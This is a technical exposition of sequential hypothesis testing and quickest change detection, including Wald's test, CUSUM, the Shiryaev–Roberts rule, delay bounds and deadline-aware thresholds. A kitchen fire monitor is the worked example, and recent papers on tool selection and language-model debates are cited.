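The designer can also derive the boundaries from costs instead of choosing error rates directly. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, studied the general problem, in which an agent can stop and act or pay for another observation. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* works through the case with two hypotheses. If p is the current probability of danger and c the cost of a reading, the lowest expected cost from here on, J(p), is the smallest of three numbers:

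J(p) = min{ p × C_miss, (1 − p) × C_false, c + E[J(p′)] }

The first is the loss from standing down, the second is the loss from acting, and the third is the loss from taking another reading and then continuing in the best way from the new probability, p′. When the probability is near 0 or 1, there is almost nothing left to learn, so another reading isn't worthwhile. It can be worthwhile only between two fixed probabilities, which correspond to two fixed values of the running sum. The best rule is therefore a sequential probability ratio test.

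Wald and Wolfowitz used this connection in reverse, showing that every such test minimizes expected loss for some set of losses assigned to errors and readings. A rival that made no more errors and took fewer readings on average would have a lower expected loss, so no such rival can exist.

The boundaries stay the same however long the test has run, because the agent can't recover its losses from past readings. If the loss from a single reading is at least C_false × C_miss / (C_false + C_miss), the agent should decide at once. If a fire is 99 times as bad as a ruined dinner, that limit is 0.99 of a ruined dinner.

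Suppose a reading costs the kitchen monitor 0.01 dinners, and that it starts at even odds because someone has reported a smell of burning. The best boundaries, in net cues, are:

| Cost of a missed fire, in ruined dinners | Cut the power at | Stand down at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | −3 |
| 9 | +3 | −5 |
| 99 | +3 | −7 |

If fires do more damage and readings cost little, only the lower boundary moves. The monitor can keep looking until one answer is nearly certain, and the cost of a miss, C_miss, determines how certain it must be before it stands down. In a single now-or-never choice, by contrast, a higher C_miss lowers the threshold for acting. Lorden's formula for low-cost readings, which Bartroff and Tartakovsky give, has the same structure. The likelihood ratio needed to accept a hypothesis is proportional to the cost of accepting it wrongly and to the prior odds against it, and inversely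 proportional to the cost of a reading.

The prior shifts both boundaries in the same direction. If only one pan in 1,000 is heading for a fire, the odds against danger are 999 to 1, or roughly 4 to the power of 5, so both boundaries in the last row rise by five. The monitor then cuts the power at plus eight, when the probability of danger is 98.5%, and stands down at minus two.

With a real stove, the agent should act before the probability of danger reaches 98.5%, because the loss of 0.01 dinners per reading leaves out the chance that the fire becomes unpreventable. If that chance is 1 in 90 per reading, waiting loses another 1.1 dinners per reading on average when the danger is real. Including this loss lowers the upper boundary to five net cues, a probability of about 51%.

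### Choosing which tool to query

Many agents can choose their next source of evidence. A program investigating a suspicious login might run a quick scan, pay for a forensic analysis or ask a language model. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) extends Wald's test to this choice. The truth is one of two states, and each tool has a price per query, an average waiting time and a separate accuracy for each state. The agent updates its probability after every answer and stops when the chance of error falls below a set limit. The aim is to minimize the total price plus a penalty for waiting.

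The best tool depends on whether the danger is real. Suppose tool X flags 60% of dangerous cases and 1% of safe ones, while tool Y flags 99% of dangerous cases and 40% of safe ones. When the danger is real, X has an information rate of 2.1 per query and Y only 0.86. X has the higher rate even though it misses far more dangers, because it rarely flags a safe case and its flags are therefore strong evidence. When there is no danger, Y has the rate of 2.1 and X has 0.86.

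Li and colleagues propose a simple policy that uses two tools, the most efficient one for confirming danger and the most efficient one for confirming safety, taking price and delay into account. The agent queries the first while danger looks more likely than not and the second otherwise, and stops when the evidence reaches one of Wald's boundaries. An exactly optimal policy may need every available tool, but they prove that the cost of the two-tool policy approaches the optimum as the tolerated error shrinks.

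Using only one tool can be much worse than using two. In one example, two tools have the same price and speed, but each is five times as informative about one state as about the other. Using only one costs three times as much as using both if the waiting penalty is proportional to the delay, and 13 times as much if the penalty grows with the square of the delay.

They also prove that, when waiting has no penalty and each answer is barely better than a coin toss, the best plan fixed in advance needs four times as many answers as the best sequential policy does on average. The factor of four comes from random variation in the evidence. With weak answers, a fixed plan's final sum has a variance of twice its mean, M, so it ends on the wrong side of zero with a probability of roughly e^(−M/4). An error rate of α then requires M to be about 4 ln(1/α), whereas a sequential policy can stop when its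 sum reaches about ln(1/α). The kitchen monitor's cues are stronger, and its advantage over a majority vote approaches a factor of 3.7.

Li and colleagues measured how well 18 language models judge solutions to university mathematics problems, using a benchmark of 1,084 solutions. They then simulated the two-model policy and compared it with a near-optimal policy that could use all 18 models. When the waiting penalty was proportional to the delay, the two-model policy cost only a few per cent more under a strict accuracy requirement, but the gap was larger under a loose one.

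The simulation drew each answer at random from the model's measured accuracy, so a model that had just made a mistake was no more likely to repeat it. Real models may misread the same solution in the same way every time. Repeated queries would then add much less evidence than they did in the simulation, and the policy's actual error rate would exceed the limit. The result is more likely to hold for tools that fail for unrelated reasons.

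An agent also has to act on the evidence it has tallied. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied language-model agents that answered questions by searching small knowledge bases in which the researchers had planted failures. The agents often remarked that a search result was useless, but rarely stopped searching as a result.

### Dangers fainter than expected

Wald's test is optimal only if the danger is as visible as the agent assumes. Suppose a lid hides some of the smoke, so that cues appear less often than in 80% of readings. The table shows what happens if the monitor still uses boundaries at four net cues:

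| Actual chance of a cue per reading | Monitor concludes "danger" | Average readings |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.6% | 6.6 |
| 60% | 83.5% | 13.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 16.0 |
| 40% | 16.5% | 13.4 |
| 20% (safe kitchen) | 0.4% | 6.6 |

When a danger produces cues in 60% of readings, the sequential test takes twice as long and misses about 17% of dangers. That is still better than a 15-reading vote, which would miss 21%. At 40%, cues are twice as common as in a safe kitchen, but the monitor usually decides there is no danger, because any danger that produces cues in fewer than half the readings lowers the sum on average.

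A designer can set the test to detect a fainter danger. If the monitor assumes a cue rate of 40%, a cue adds 0.69 to the sum and an empty reading subtracts 0.29, so the sum rises on average whenever cues appear in more than about 29% of readings. But at a true cue rate of 40%, the information rate is only 0.10 per reading, so the monitor would need about 53 readings to reach a likelihood ratio of 256. It would need about 11 even if the danger were as visible as in the original example.

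The test takes longest in the ambiguous case, when cues appear in half the readings. It then averages 16 readings, more than the fixed vote, and one test in nine takes more than 30. Bartroff and Tartakovsky note that Wald's test can take much longer than a fixed sample in such in-between cases. Nobody has found a test that exactly minimises the worst-case average length. Lorden's near-optimal solution for a chosen in-between case combines two one-sided tests, and its boundaries move closer together as the test goes on.

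A simpler remedy is to cap the number of readings. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) uses Wald's test to decide when a group of language models has debated a question long enough. A judge model scores their agreement after each round. If the running sum hasn't reached either boundary by the last permitted round, the system stops and marks the answer "best-effort". If the kitchen monitor stops any unfinished test after 15 readings and goes with the majority, its error rate rises from 1 in 257 to 1 in 154.

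### After the test says "no danger"

An agent that finds no danger can safely stop observing only if the danger can't begin later. In the canola oil test described earlier, a camera would have shown no smoke for the first seven minutes. A monitor switched on with the burner would probably have classified the pan as safe within seconds, stopped observing, and missed the fire.

The monitor could start a new test whenever the last one ends in "no danger". In a safe kitchen, each test lasts 6.6 seconds on average and one in 257 ends in a false alarm, so the mean time to a false alarm is 257 × 6.6 seconds, or about 28 minutes. If smoke appears partway through a test, the count may already be at minus three, and the monitor must first make up that deficit or wait for the next test.

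## Detecting when a danger begins

A restarted Wald test can lose time offsetting outdated evidence. *Quickest change detection*, the branch of statistics that deals with this problem, assumes that readings follow one distribution before onset and another after it. In the kitchen, a cue appears in 20% of readings before onset and in 80% afterwards. The agent knows both distributions but not when onset will come, and the readings are independent.

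The theory treats onset as the moment the readings change. For the pan, that is when smoke becomes visible, about seven minutes after the cook walks out, so the delays below don't include those seven minutes.

### Tracking the probability that danger has begun

In the early 1960s Shiryaev solved the problem for an agent that knows how often dangers begin. Let ρ be the chance that danger begins in any given second if it hasn't begun already, and let p be the probability that it has begun by now. The agent updates p after each reading in two steps:

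1. Allow for an onset since the last reading: p̃ = p + (1 − p) × ρ
2. Apply Bayes' rule: new odds = p̃ / (1 − p̃) × likelihood ratio of the reading

Suppose ρ is 1 in 1,000. With each empty reading, the first step adds about 1/1,000 to p and the second divides the odds by four. Over a long run of empty readings, p settles at about 0.03% and falls no further, so an hour of safe cooking doesn't make a later danger slower to detect. If cues then appear, five in a row raise p to 63% and eight raise it to 99%.

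Shiryaev looked for the rule with the shortest average delay among those that commit before onset with probability α at most. The best rule commits as soon as p reaches a fixed threshold. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, derive it from a cost equation like the one for Wald's test:

J(p) = min{ λ(1 − p), p + E[J(p′)] }

The first term is the expected loss from committing now, where λ is the number of readings of delay that would do as much harm as a false action. The second is the expected loss from waiting, which is one reading of delay if the danger has already begun, plus the expected loss from the new probability, p′. Wald's problem had a third option, standing down for good, which gave the test its lower boundary. That option is missing here, so there is only one threshold. The threshold stays constant because a danger that has not yet begun is equally likely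 to begin in any given second.

A threshold of 1 − α keeps the rate of false actions within the limit. If the agent commits only when p is at least 99%, the chance that the danger hasn't begun is at most 1% each time. The actual rate of false actions is usually lower, because p tends to jump past the threshold. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated noisy measurements whose average rises by one standard deviation at onset, with ρ at 1 in 100. A threshold of 99% gave false actions in 0.56% of runs and an average delay of 13.9 measurements. Raising the threshold to odds of 100,000 to 1 made false actions a thousand times rarer and only doubled the delay, to 27.6 measurements.

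When α is small, the formula for the delay is ln(1/α) / (information rate + |ln(1 − ρ)|). Expecting a danger therefore has the same effect as extra evidence in each reading. In the kitchen example, it adds 0.001 to an information rate of 0.83, which makes no practical difference. If dangers were common and the readings almost uninformative, the agent could do nearly as well by ignoring the readings and committing after a set time.

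### Two kinds of worst case

For rare dangers, nobody may have a good estimate of ρ. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, and Pollak (1985), in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, proposed formulations that don't need one. In both, the mean time to false alarm must be at least a chosen value, γ. The best rule is then the one with the shortest average delay in the worst case, which the two formulations define differently.

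Lorden measures detection delay for the worst moment of onset and the worst readings that could have come before it. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) calls this the "worst-worst-case" delay. Pollak also uses the worst moment of onset but averages over the earlier readings, given that they haven't already caused a false alarm.

The restarted Wald test has a different delay under each measure. With boundaries at plus and minus four net cues, its mean time to false alarm is 1,700 readings. Lorden's delay is 10.0 readings, the average after the worst history, which leaves the count at minus three when the danger begins. Pollak's delay is 8.8 readings, the average over all possible counts when the danger begins at the worst moment. That moment is just after the third reading, when the count is at minus three about half the time. If the danger begins at a random moment long after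 the monitor was switched on, the average delay is 8.2 readings.

*State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* prefers Pollak's measure and describes Lorden's as overly pessimistic. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential Change Detection Revisited*, disagrees. Pollak and Shiryaev both assume that the moment of onset does not depend on the earlier readings, whereas Lorden allows for the possibility that it does. A cook may well leave the room because the pan has been quiet for a while, and an intruder who can see what the camera sees may deliberately choose a quiet moment. In such cases the earlier readings that most delay detection are also the likely ones, and Lorden's measure is the safer guide. Moustakides also warns that simulations in which researchers pick onset times without regard to the readings favour rules designed on the assumption that the two are unrelated.

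### CUSUM line by line

Page's rule from 1954 needs only a running sum and a threshold:

1. Start the sum at zero.
2. Take a reading and add its log-likelihood ratio to the sum.
3. If the sum is now negative, reset it to zero.
4. If the sum has reached the threshold, commit. Otherwise, go back to line 2.

Line 2 makes the sum drift. In the kitchen, most readings before onset are empty, so the sum falls by an average of 0.83 per reading (0.6 net cues). After onset, it rises by the same amount on average.

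Line 3 prevents a deficit from building up during safe cooking. A negative sum means the readings since the last reset are more likely if there has been no danger than if there has been danger since then. Those readings are not evidence against a danger that begins with the next reading, so the rule discards them.

The table shows CUSUM over twelve readings with a threshold of five net cues. The danger begins with reading 6. The last column is for the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, described below.

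| Reading | Cue? | Sum without resets | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | −1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | no | −2 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 3 | yes | −1 | 1 | 5.25 |
| 4 | no | −2 | 0 | 1.56 |
| 5 | no | −3 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 6 (onset) | yes | −2 | 1 | 6.56 |
| 7 | yes | −1 | 2 | 30.25 |
| 8 | no | −2 | 1 | 7.81 |
| 9 | yes | −1 | 2 | 35.25 |
| 10 | yes | 0 | 3 | 145 |
| 11 | yes | 1 | 4 | 584 |
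| 12 | yes | 2 | 5: commit | 2,340 |

An agent using CUSUM commits to acting at the seventh dangerous reading, when the sum without resets is only two. The CUSUM value equals the sum without resets minus its lowest point so far, which here is 2 − (−3) = 5. As Xie and colleagues explain, this is the same as trying every possible moment of onset and keeping the one that the readings support best. The last zero in the CUSUM also gives an estimate of when the danger began, which here is reading 6, the correct answer.

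Shewhart's older control charts test each reading separately. When a cue is either present or absent, the only useful chart of this kind signals danger at the first cue. In a safe kitchen, this produces a false alarm after five seconds on average.

### What each extra cue buys

For the kitchen monitor, the mean time to false alarm and the delay can both be worked out exactly. Let c be the chance of a cue, and let U(k) be the average number of readings the sum takes to rise from k net cues to k + 1. From zero, U(0) = 1/c, because empty readings leave the sum where it is. From any higher value, an empty reading lowers the sum by one, and it has to climb back first:

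U(k) = (1 + (1 − c) × U(k − 1)) / c

In a safe kitchen, where c is 0.2, the five steps up to a threshold of five take on average 5, 25, 105, 425 and 1,705 readings, for a total of 2,265. In a dangerous one, where c is 0.8, they take 1.25, 1.56, 1.64, 1.66 and 1.67, for a total of 7.8.

| Threshold, in net cues | Mean time to false alarm, in readings | At one reading a second | Mean delay, in readings | ln(mean time to false alarm) / information rate |
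|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 560 | 9 minutes | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 2,265 | 38 minutes | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| 6 | 9,090 | 2.5 hours | 9.4 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 2,330,150 | 27 days | 16.1 | 17.6 |

Each additional cue multiplies the time between false alarms by about four and adds less than two readings of delay. At a threshold of ten, someone who cooks for an hour a day would have dinner interrupted by a false alarm about once every 21 months, and the monitor would still cut the power 16 seconds after smoke appeared.

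These delays assume that the sum is at zero when the danger begins. This is the worst case for CUSUM under both Lorden's measure and Pollak's, so the two give the same figure. In a safe kitchen the sum is at zero about three quarters of the time, so the average delay is only slightly shorter if the danger begins at a random moment. With a threshold of five, it is 7.4 instead of 7.8.

CUSUM with a threshold of five has a longer mean time to false alarm than the restarted Wald test (2,265 readings versus 1,700) and a shorter delay on all three measures. With a threshold of six, it also beats the rule of committing after five cues in a row, which takes 10.3 seconds to detect a danger and gives a false alarm every 65 minutes.

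A designer who can't calculate the exact figures can set the threshold at ln(γ), which guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least γ. Bartroff and Tartakovsky trace this guarantee to Lorden's view of CUSUM as a series of one-sided Wald tests, with a new one starting at every reading. This threshold is conservative. For a mean of 2,265 readings between false alarms, it is 7.7, or 5.6 net cues, which the monitor has to round up to six, although five would have been enough.

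The fraction of a monitor's alarms that are false depends on how often real dangers begin, as well as on the mean time to false alarm. A monitor with a threshold of ten gives a false alarm once in 27 days of watching. If real dangers also began once in 27 days, about half its alarms would be false. If they began once in 270 days, about ten in eleven would be. Whether that fraction is acceptable depends on the ratio of harms, as it did for a single decision.

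### The Shiryaev–Roberts rule

CUSUM keeps only the best-supported moment of onset. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule adds up the likelihood ratios for all of them. After each reading, the agent updates a number R, which starts at zero:

R ← (1 + R) × likelihood ratio of the reading

The 1 represents the possibility that the danger begins with this reading, and R covers the possibilities that it began earlier. The agent commits when R crosses a threshold, A. In the table of twelve readings, R rises from 0.64 just before onset to 2,340 at reading 12, so with a threshold of 2,265 the agent would have committed at the same moment as with CUSUM.

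A is easy to choose because the mean time to false alarm, counted in readings, is at least A. In a safe kitchen the average likelihood ratio is 1 (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1/4), so R grows by one per reading on average. The average value of R when the rule commits therefore equals the average number of readings taken by then, and the rule commits only once R is at least A.

Shiryaev's rule also reduces to this one as ρ approaches zero. An agent that knows ρ can multiply it by R to get the approximate odds that the danger has begun. If dangers begin once in 1,000 seconds, an R of 2,340 gives odds of 2.3 to 1, or a probability of about 70%. If they begin once in 100,000 seconds, the same R gives a probability of only about 2%. A CUSUM value can't be converted as directly because it accounts for only one possible moment of onset.

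In practice the two rules perform similarly, but *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* describes one situation in which Shiryaev–Roberts is exactly optimal. Pollak and Tartakovsky proved in 2009 that if the monitor restarts after every false alarm, and the danger comes only after many of them, no other rule with the same mean time to false alarm has a shorter average delay. Lorden's and Pollak's formulations both stop at the first alarm, so this one better describes a security system that runs for months before a real attack.

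### Why no rule can be much faster

For long times to false alarm, the shortest possible delay is about:

ln(mean time to false alarm) / information rate

The reason is that a rule can respond only to the readings, and a safe kitchen sometimes produces the same readings as a dangerous one. Suppose a rule usually commits within m readings of onset, and let I be the information rate. The log-likelihood ratios of m dangerous readings add up to about m × I, so a typical stream of m dangerous readings is about e^(mI) times as probable under danger as without it. In a safe kitchen, each stretch of m readings therefore triggers a false alarm with a probability of at least roughly e^(−mI). The mean time to false alarm, γ, can't be much longer than m × e^(mI), so m is at least about ln(γ/m) / I. As γ grows, the m inside the logarithm matters less, and the bound approaches ln(γ) / I.

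Lorden proved this limit for his measure of delay, and Tze Leung Lai later proved it for Pollak's. Lai's version also covers readings that depend on one another, replacing I with the long-run average evidence per reading. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) uses the same argument for rules that cap the probability of *ever* giving a false alarm at α. As α shrinks, the chance that such a rule detects a danger within, say, 99% of ln(1/α) / I readings falls to zero, so an agent can't avoid this limit by accepting some long delays in exchange for many short ones.

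The formula is asymptotic, so it isn't a strict lower bound on the delay at a given threshold. As the last column of the threshold table shows, it gives 9.3 readings at a threshold of five, but CUSUM takes only 7.8. The theorem concerns only the ratio between the shortest possible delay and the formula's value as the mean time to false alarm goes to infinity. In the kitchen example, the formula is about 1.5 readings too high at every threshold, so the relative error shrinks as the delay grows. CUSUM's delay is 84% of the formula's value at a threshold of five and 91% at ten, and it continues to rise towards 100%. A designer can use the formula to estimate how the delay grows, but should calculate or simulate the delay itself.

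### Proofs of optimality

Page designed CUSUM to be practical and did not prove it optimal. In 1971 Lorden proved that it is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the ratio of its worst-case delay to the best possible one approaches 1 as the mean time to false alarm grows. In 1986 Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for any mean time to false alarm, and Ya'acov Ritov published a different proof in 1990. So if the readings are independent and the agent has the right distributions, no rule with a mean time to false alarm of at least 2,265 readings can have a shorter worst-case delay, by Lorden's measure, than the kitchen monitor's 7.8 readings.

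Pollak's problem took much longer to solve. In 1985 he modified the Shiryaev–Roberts rule to start from a random value of R, chosen so that the average delay is the same no matter when the danger begins. The gap between that delay and the best possible one shrinks to zero as the mean time to false alarm grows. *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (Tajer, 2026) gave the first general solution for a fixed mean time to false alarm.

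Tajer fixes a maximum delay, r, and maximises the mean time to false alarm, rather than fixing the mean time to false alarm and minimising the delay. Every condition in this version is linear in the probabilities that the rule has not yet raised an alarm after each possible history. The smallest r that allows the required mean time to false alarm solves Pollak's problem. Tajer proves that a rule achieving this r always exists, and gives a procedure for calculating rules as close to optimal as desired. These rules work much like Shiryaev–Roberts, except that the number added at each step and the threshold may change over time.

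The best rule has a simple formula only in special cases. For the kitchen monitor, the formula covers mean times to false alarm of up to five readings. At exactly five, the best rule is to commit at the first cue, with a delay of 1.25 readings. In another of Tajer's examples, cues appear in a quarter of safe readings and half of dangerous ones. If the mean time to false alarm must be at least two readings, the best rule commits at every cue and, with probability one third, after each empty reading. Its delay is 1.5 readings, while no standard Shiryaev–Roberts rule has a delay below 2 readings, even with the best starting value.

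The gains are smaller in Tajer's calculations for noisy measurements whose average shifts when the danger begins. With a mean time to false alarm of 10, the new rules beat the best-tuned Shiryaev–Roberts rule by about 2% at most. A kitchen monitor needs thousands or millions of readings between false alarms, and older asymptotic results show even less room for improvement at that scale. Tajer's solution settles a theoretical question open since 1985, but designers have little reason to replace CUSUM with the new rules.

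### Better evidence or more false alarms

A designer who wants a shorter delay can lower the threshold or improve the evidence. The delay is roughly inversely proportional to the information rate, so doubling the rate roughly halves the delay. Lowering the threshold allows more false alarms and helps less, because the delay shrinks only with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms.

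Suppose a better camera shows a cue in 90% of dangerous readings and 10% of safe ones. This raises the information rate from 0.83 to 1.76. The table compares that improvement with lowering the threshold on the old camera:

| Monitor | Threshold, in net cues | Mean time to false alarm, in readings | Mean delay, in readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old camera | 6 | 9,090 | 9.4 |
| Old camera, lower threshold | 3 | 135 | 4.5 |
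| Better camera | 4 | 9,220 | 4.8 |

The better camera halves the delay and gives slightly fewer false alarms. The lower threshold achieves about the same delay but gives 67 times as many false alarms.

Taking readings more often also shortens the delay in seconds, provided that each reading contains new information. A second camera that sees the same puff of smoke from the same angle adds little. If its readings were independent of the first camera's, the monitor would collect evidence twice as fast and reach a threshold of ten in 8 seconds instead of 16. False alarms would come every 13 days instead of every 27, because the monitor would also process safe readings twice as fast. Raising the threshold by one would more than make up for the extra false alarms and add less than a second to the delay.

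Uncertainty about what is normal reduces the information rate. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) extends the lower bound on delay to agents that know only a range of possible distributions. The bound then depends on the information rate measured against the safe distribution that is hardest to tell apart from the danger. If ordinary cooking could produce cues in up to 40% of readings, the kitchen monitor's rate would fall from 0.83 to 0.33, and the lower bound on its delay would be two and a half times as long.

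The logarithm also means that reducing false alarms adds little delay when the evidence is good. Making them ten times rarer adds about 2.8 readings of delay for the kitchen monitor, but about 460 for the faint signal that Xie and colleagues plot, a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation. Even 2.8 readings are too many when a cyclist is 1.5 seconds away and readings come once a second. An average delay also doesn't show how often the agent will commit in time.

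## Acting before a deadline

Suppose one monitor always cuts the power seven seconds after smoke appears. Another takes two seconds in half of cases and ten in the other half. The second has the shorter average delay, six seconds. But if the power must be cut within eight seconds to prevent a fire, the first monitor prevents every fire and the second only half.

### The usable window

The *usable window* is the period in which a commitment still prevents the harm:

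usable window = time from onset to harm − lead time − computing time

Computing time is how long the agent takes to turn a reading into a decision. The infant on the crib rail falls about eight seconds after starting to climb. If a parent takes five seconds to reach the crib and the model takes two to process the video, the usable window is one second. If the parent takes seven, there is no usable window, so a better stopping rule can't help.

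In the kitchen, smoke becomes visible about 120 seconds before ignition and cutting the power takes 30 seconds, which leaves the monitor 90 seconds minus its computing time. If a badly placed camera picks up smoke only 40 seconds before ignition and the monitor needs two seconds to compute, it has eight seconds, or eight readings, from the moment the readings change.

The chance that CUSUM commits within those eight readings can be calculated exactly. Let q(n, k) be the probability that, after n dangerous readings, the monitor hasn't yet committed and its sum stands at k net cues. The sum starts at zero, so q(0, 0) = 1. Each reading then moves 80% of the probability up one step and 20% down one, except that an empty reading at zero leaves the sum at zero:

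q(n + 1, k) = 0.8 × q(n, k − 1) + 0.2 × q(n, k + 1), for k of 1 or more

q(n + 1, 0) = 0.2 × q(n, 0) + 0.2 × q(n, 1)

Any case that reaches the threshold counts as a commitment and drops out of the calculation. With a threshold of four, the monitor has committed by the fourth reading in 41% of fires, by the sixth in 70% and by the eighth in 86%.

| Threshold, in net cues | Commits within eight readings | Mean time to false alarm |
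|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 2 minutes |
| 4 | 86% | 9 minutes |
| 5 | 67% | 38 minutes |
| 6 | 53% | 2.5 hours |
| 8 | 17% | 40 hours |

With a threshold of five, the average delay is 7.8 readings, just inside the window, but the monitor is too late for one fire in three. A threshold of ten looked good when only the average delay mattered, but the monitor can't get from zero to ten in eight readings.

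Lowering the threshold from five to four prevents another 19 of every 100 fires but adds nearly five false alarms an hour. If a fire is as bad as 99 ruined dinners, the change is worthwhile only if dangerous pans occur more than about once every four hours of cooking. They are much rarer in any ordinary home, so the monitor should keep the higher threshold, or raise it further, and miss many of the fires that leave it so little time. Faster computing is a better remedy, because saving one second gives the monitor a ninth reading, which raises its success rate at a threshold of five from 67% to 79% without adding any false alarms.

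### Why the threshold should fall

These calculations assume a window of known length. Frazier and Yu (2007), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, studied an agent that must decide which of two hypotheses is true, knowing only how likely the deadline is to fall at each moment. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, c for each reading, and d for missing the deadline. As in Wald's test, the best rule is to keep looking while the probability that one particular hypothesis is true lies between two thresholds. But here the thresholds move closer together over time, so the agent accepts weaker evidence the longer it has been looking.

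The reason is the same as for a single extra look: the chance that looking again makes the action too late rises as time passes. The kitchen monitor shows the size of the effect. Suppose a dangerous pan is equally likely to ignite in any of the next five seconds, and that cutting the power works right up to ignition. A fire is again 99 times as bad as a ruined dinner. Working backwards from the last second gives the probability of danger at which the monitor should act, taking into account all the readings it could still get:

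| Chance that a dangerous pan ignites before the next reading | Act if the probability of danger is above |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 4 | 2.1% |
| 1 in 3 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 2 | 1.3% |
| certain | 1.0% |

The last row is the now-or-never threshold, because there is no time for another look.

Frazier and Yu's proof assumes that the risk of running out of time never falls as the agent waits. Many common distributions satisfy this, including the normal, the uniform and the gamma distributions they used in most of their simulations. The risk does fall when a danger tends to strike either early or much later. Once the early period has passed safely, the agent has time again and can require more evidence before acting. The proof also assumes that missing the deadline is at least as bad as guessing (d of at least 0.5). Otherwise an agent that is still unsure may prefer to let time run out,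 and its thresholds can move apart.

They also state that the two thresholds must eventually meet if the deadline is certain to come at some point, but their argument works only if the risk of the deadline arriving at each step rises high enough. If that risk is the same at every step, an agent that has waited an hour is in the same position as one that has just started, so its thresholds don't change.

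In Frazier and Yu's simulations, cues appeared in 55% of readings under one hypothesis and 45% under the other, with a deadline after 40 readings on average. When the agent was less sure of the deadline, its decision thresholds narrowed earlier, because the deadline might come well before the average. A larger penalty for missing the deadline also made them narrow earlier, but the shift grew slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the penalty. An agent therefore needs a good estimate of how much time it has, but it can choose its timing reasonably well without a precise estimate of the harm.

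### When the harm itself ends the watch

In that model, the deadline is unrelated to which hypothesis is true. A fire is a different kind of deadline, because only a dangerous pan can catch fire. *Balancing Suspense and Surprise* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2016) models a decision maker trying to predict an adverse event, such as a hospital patient's sudden deterioration, whose prediction is useless once the event happens.

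If nothing has happened yet, that is itself evidence of safety. Bayes' rule gains a third factor:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the readings × chance that a real danger would not have struck yet

If nine in ten patients in danger would have deteriorated by now and this one hasn't, the odds of danger are a tenth of what they were. The probability of danger therefore gradually falls between tests, even if nobody looks at the patient.

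Their decision maker also chooses when to look. Each test costs money, so it can't observe continuously, but after each result it can calculate the best time for the next test. Waiting longer gives the patient's condition more time to change, so the next result is likely to shift the prediction further, which they call "surprise". It also raises the chance that the patient deteriorates before the next test, which they call "suspense". The right moment to stop depends on the latest reading as well as the probability of danger, because if two patients are equally likely to deteriorate eventually, the one with the worse reading has less time left.

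The model assigns separate penalties to wrongly predicting safety and to giving no prediction before the event. This is useful for a monitor that can call for help in more than one way, since a late alarm may still get people out of the house when a confident "no danger" would have kept them inside.

In *Grab It Before It's Gone*, Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues (2026) studied a more general deadline that depends on the hidden truth. Their example is a company interviewing a job applicant. The interview gives a noisy signal of ability, and the company can make an offer at any time, but another employer may hire the applicant first, and is likely to do so sooner if the applicant is good. The best rule is still to act when the probability that the applicant is good crosses a boundary. But that boundary need not fall steadily, and they could not prove that it is continuous in general.

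Much of the apparent contradiction with Frazier and Yu comes from what the probability includes. Campbell and colleagues apply their threshold to the probability calculated from the signal alone. On that scale, the thresholds for the pan that may ignite within five seconds rise from 2.5% to 2.6%, 2.8%, 3.3% and finally 4.8%. They rise because four out of five dangerous pans would already have caught fire by the last reading, so the cues have to be strong enough to outweigh the absence of flames. When the probability also takes the absence of flames into account, these thresholds become the falling ones in the table.

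Campbell and colleagues prove a general version of this, adjusting the boundary for the size of the gain and the loss and for the chance that each kind of opportunity is still open. The adjusted boundary never rises as long as the rate at which bad opportunities disappear doesn't fall and the extra rate at which good ones disappear doesn't fall either. In the kitchen, the good opportunity is the chance to prevent a real fire, and the bad one is a needless shutoff, which is always possible. The conditions then reduce to Frazier and Yu's condition that the risk of running out of time never falls.

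### Rules built for a window

In all of these models, the danger is either present from the start or absent throughout. If a danger can begin while the agent is observing, the agent needs a rule for acting soon enough after it begins, whenever that is.

*Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) replaces the average delay with *latency*, the number of readings within which the agent commits with a chosen probability, whenever the danger begins during the watch. If the designer accepts committing late for 15% of dangers, the kitchen monitor with a threshold of four has a latency of eight readings. The paper also replaces the mean time to false alarm with the probability of any false alarm during a watch of T readings.

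For long watches, they prove that the latency of any rule is at least about:

(ln T + ln(1/δ_F) + ln(1 − δ_F − δ_D)) / K

Here δ_F is the tolerated probability of a false alarm, δ_D is the tolerated probability of being late, and K is the logarithm of the average likelihood ratio under danger. For the kitchen monitor, K is ln(0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1/4), or 1.18. Suppose it watches for a day, and the tolerated probabilities are 1% for a false alarm and 5% for being late. The formula gives 13.5 readings, so a window of eight readings is probably too short for any rule to meet those targets. The result is approximate because the theorem concerns the limit of ever longer watches.

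An agent may not know how long its watch will last. With a constant threshold, CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm, so Huang and Veeravalli raise the threshold with the logarithm of the time on watch. In one version of their rule, with a 1% limit on false alarms, the kitchen monitor would need 10 net cues after a minute, 16 after an hour and 21 after a day. The limit then holds for a watch of any length. The latency grows in proportion to ln T, like the lower bound, but with a larger multiplier.

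The two evidence thresholds move in opposite directions because they depend on different times. Frazier and Yu's falls as a particular deadline approaches. Huang and Veeravalli's rises with the time spent watching, because a longer watch gives more opportunities for a false alarm and the total chance of one must stay within the same 1%. A rising threshold is a poor choice for a monitor that runs for months, since a fire in the third month is no less urgent than one on the first day. Limiting the *rate* of false alarms avoids this problem.

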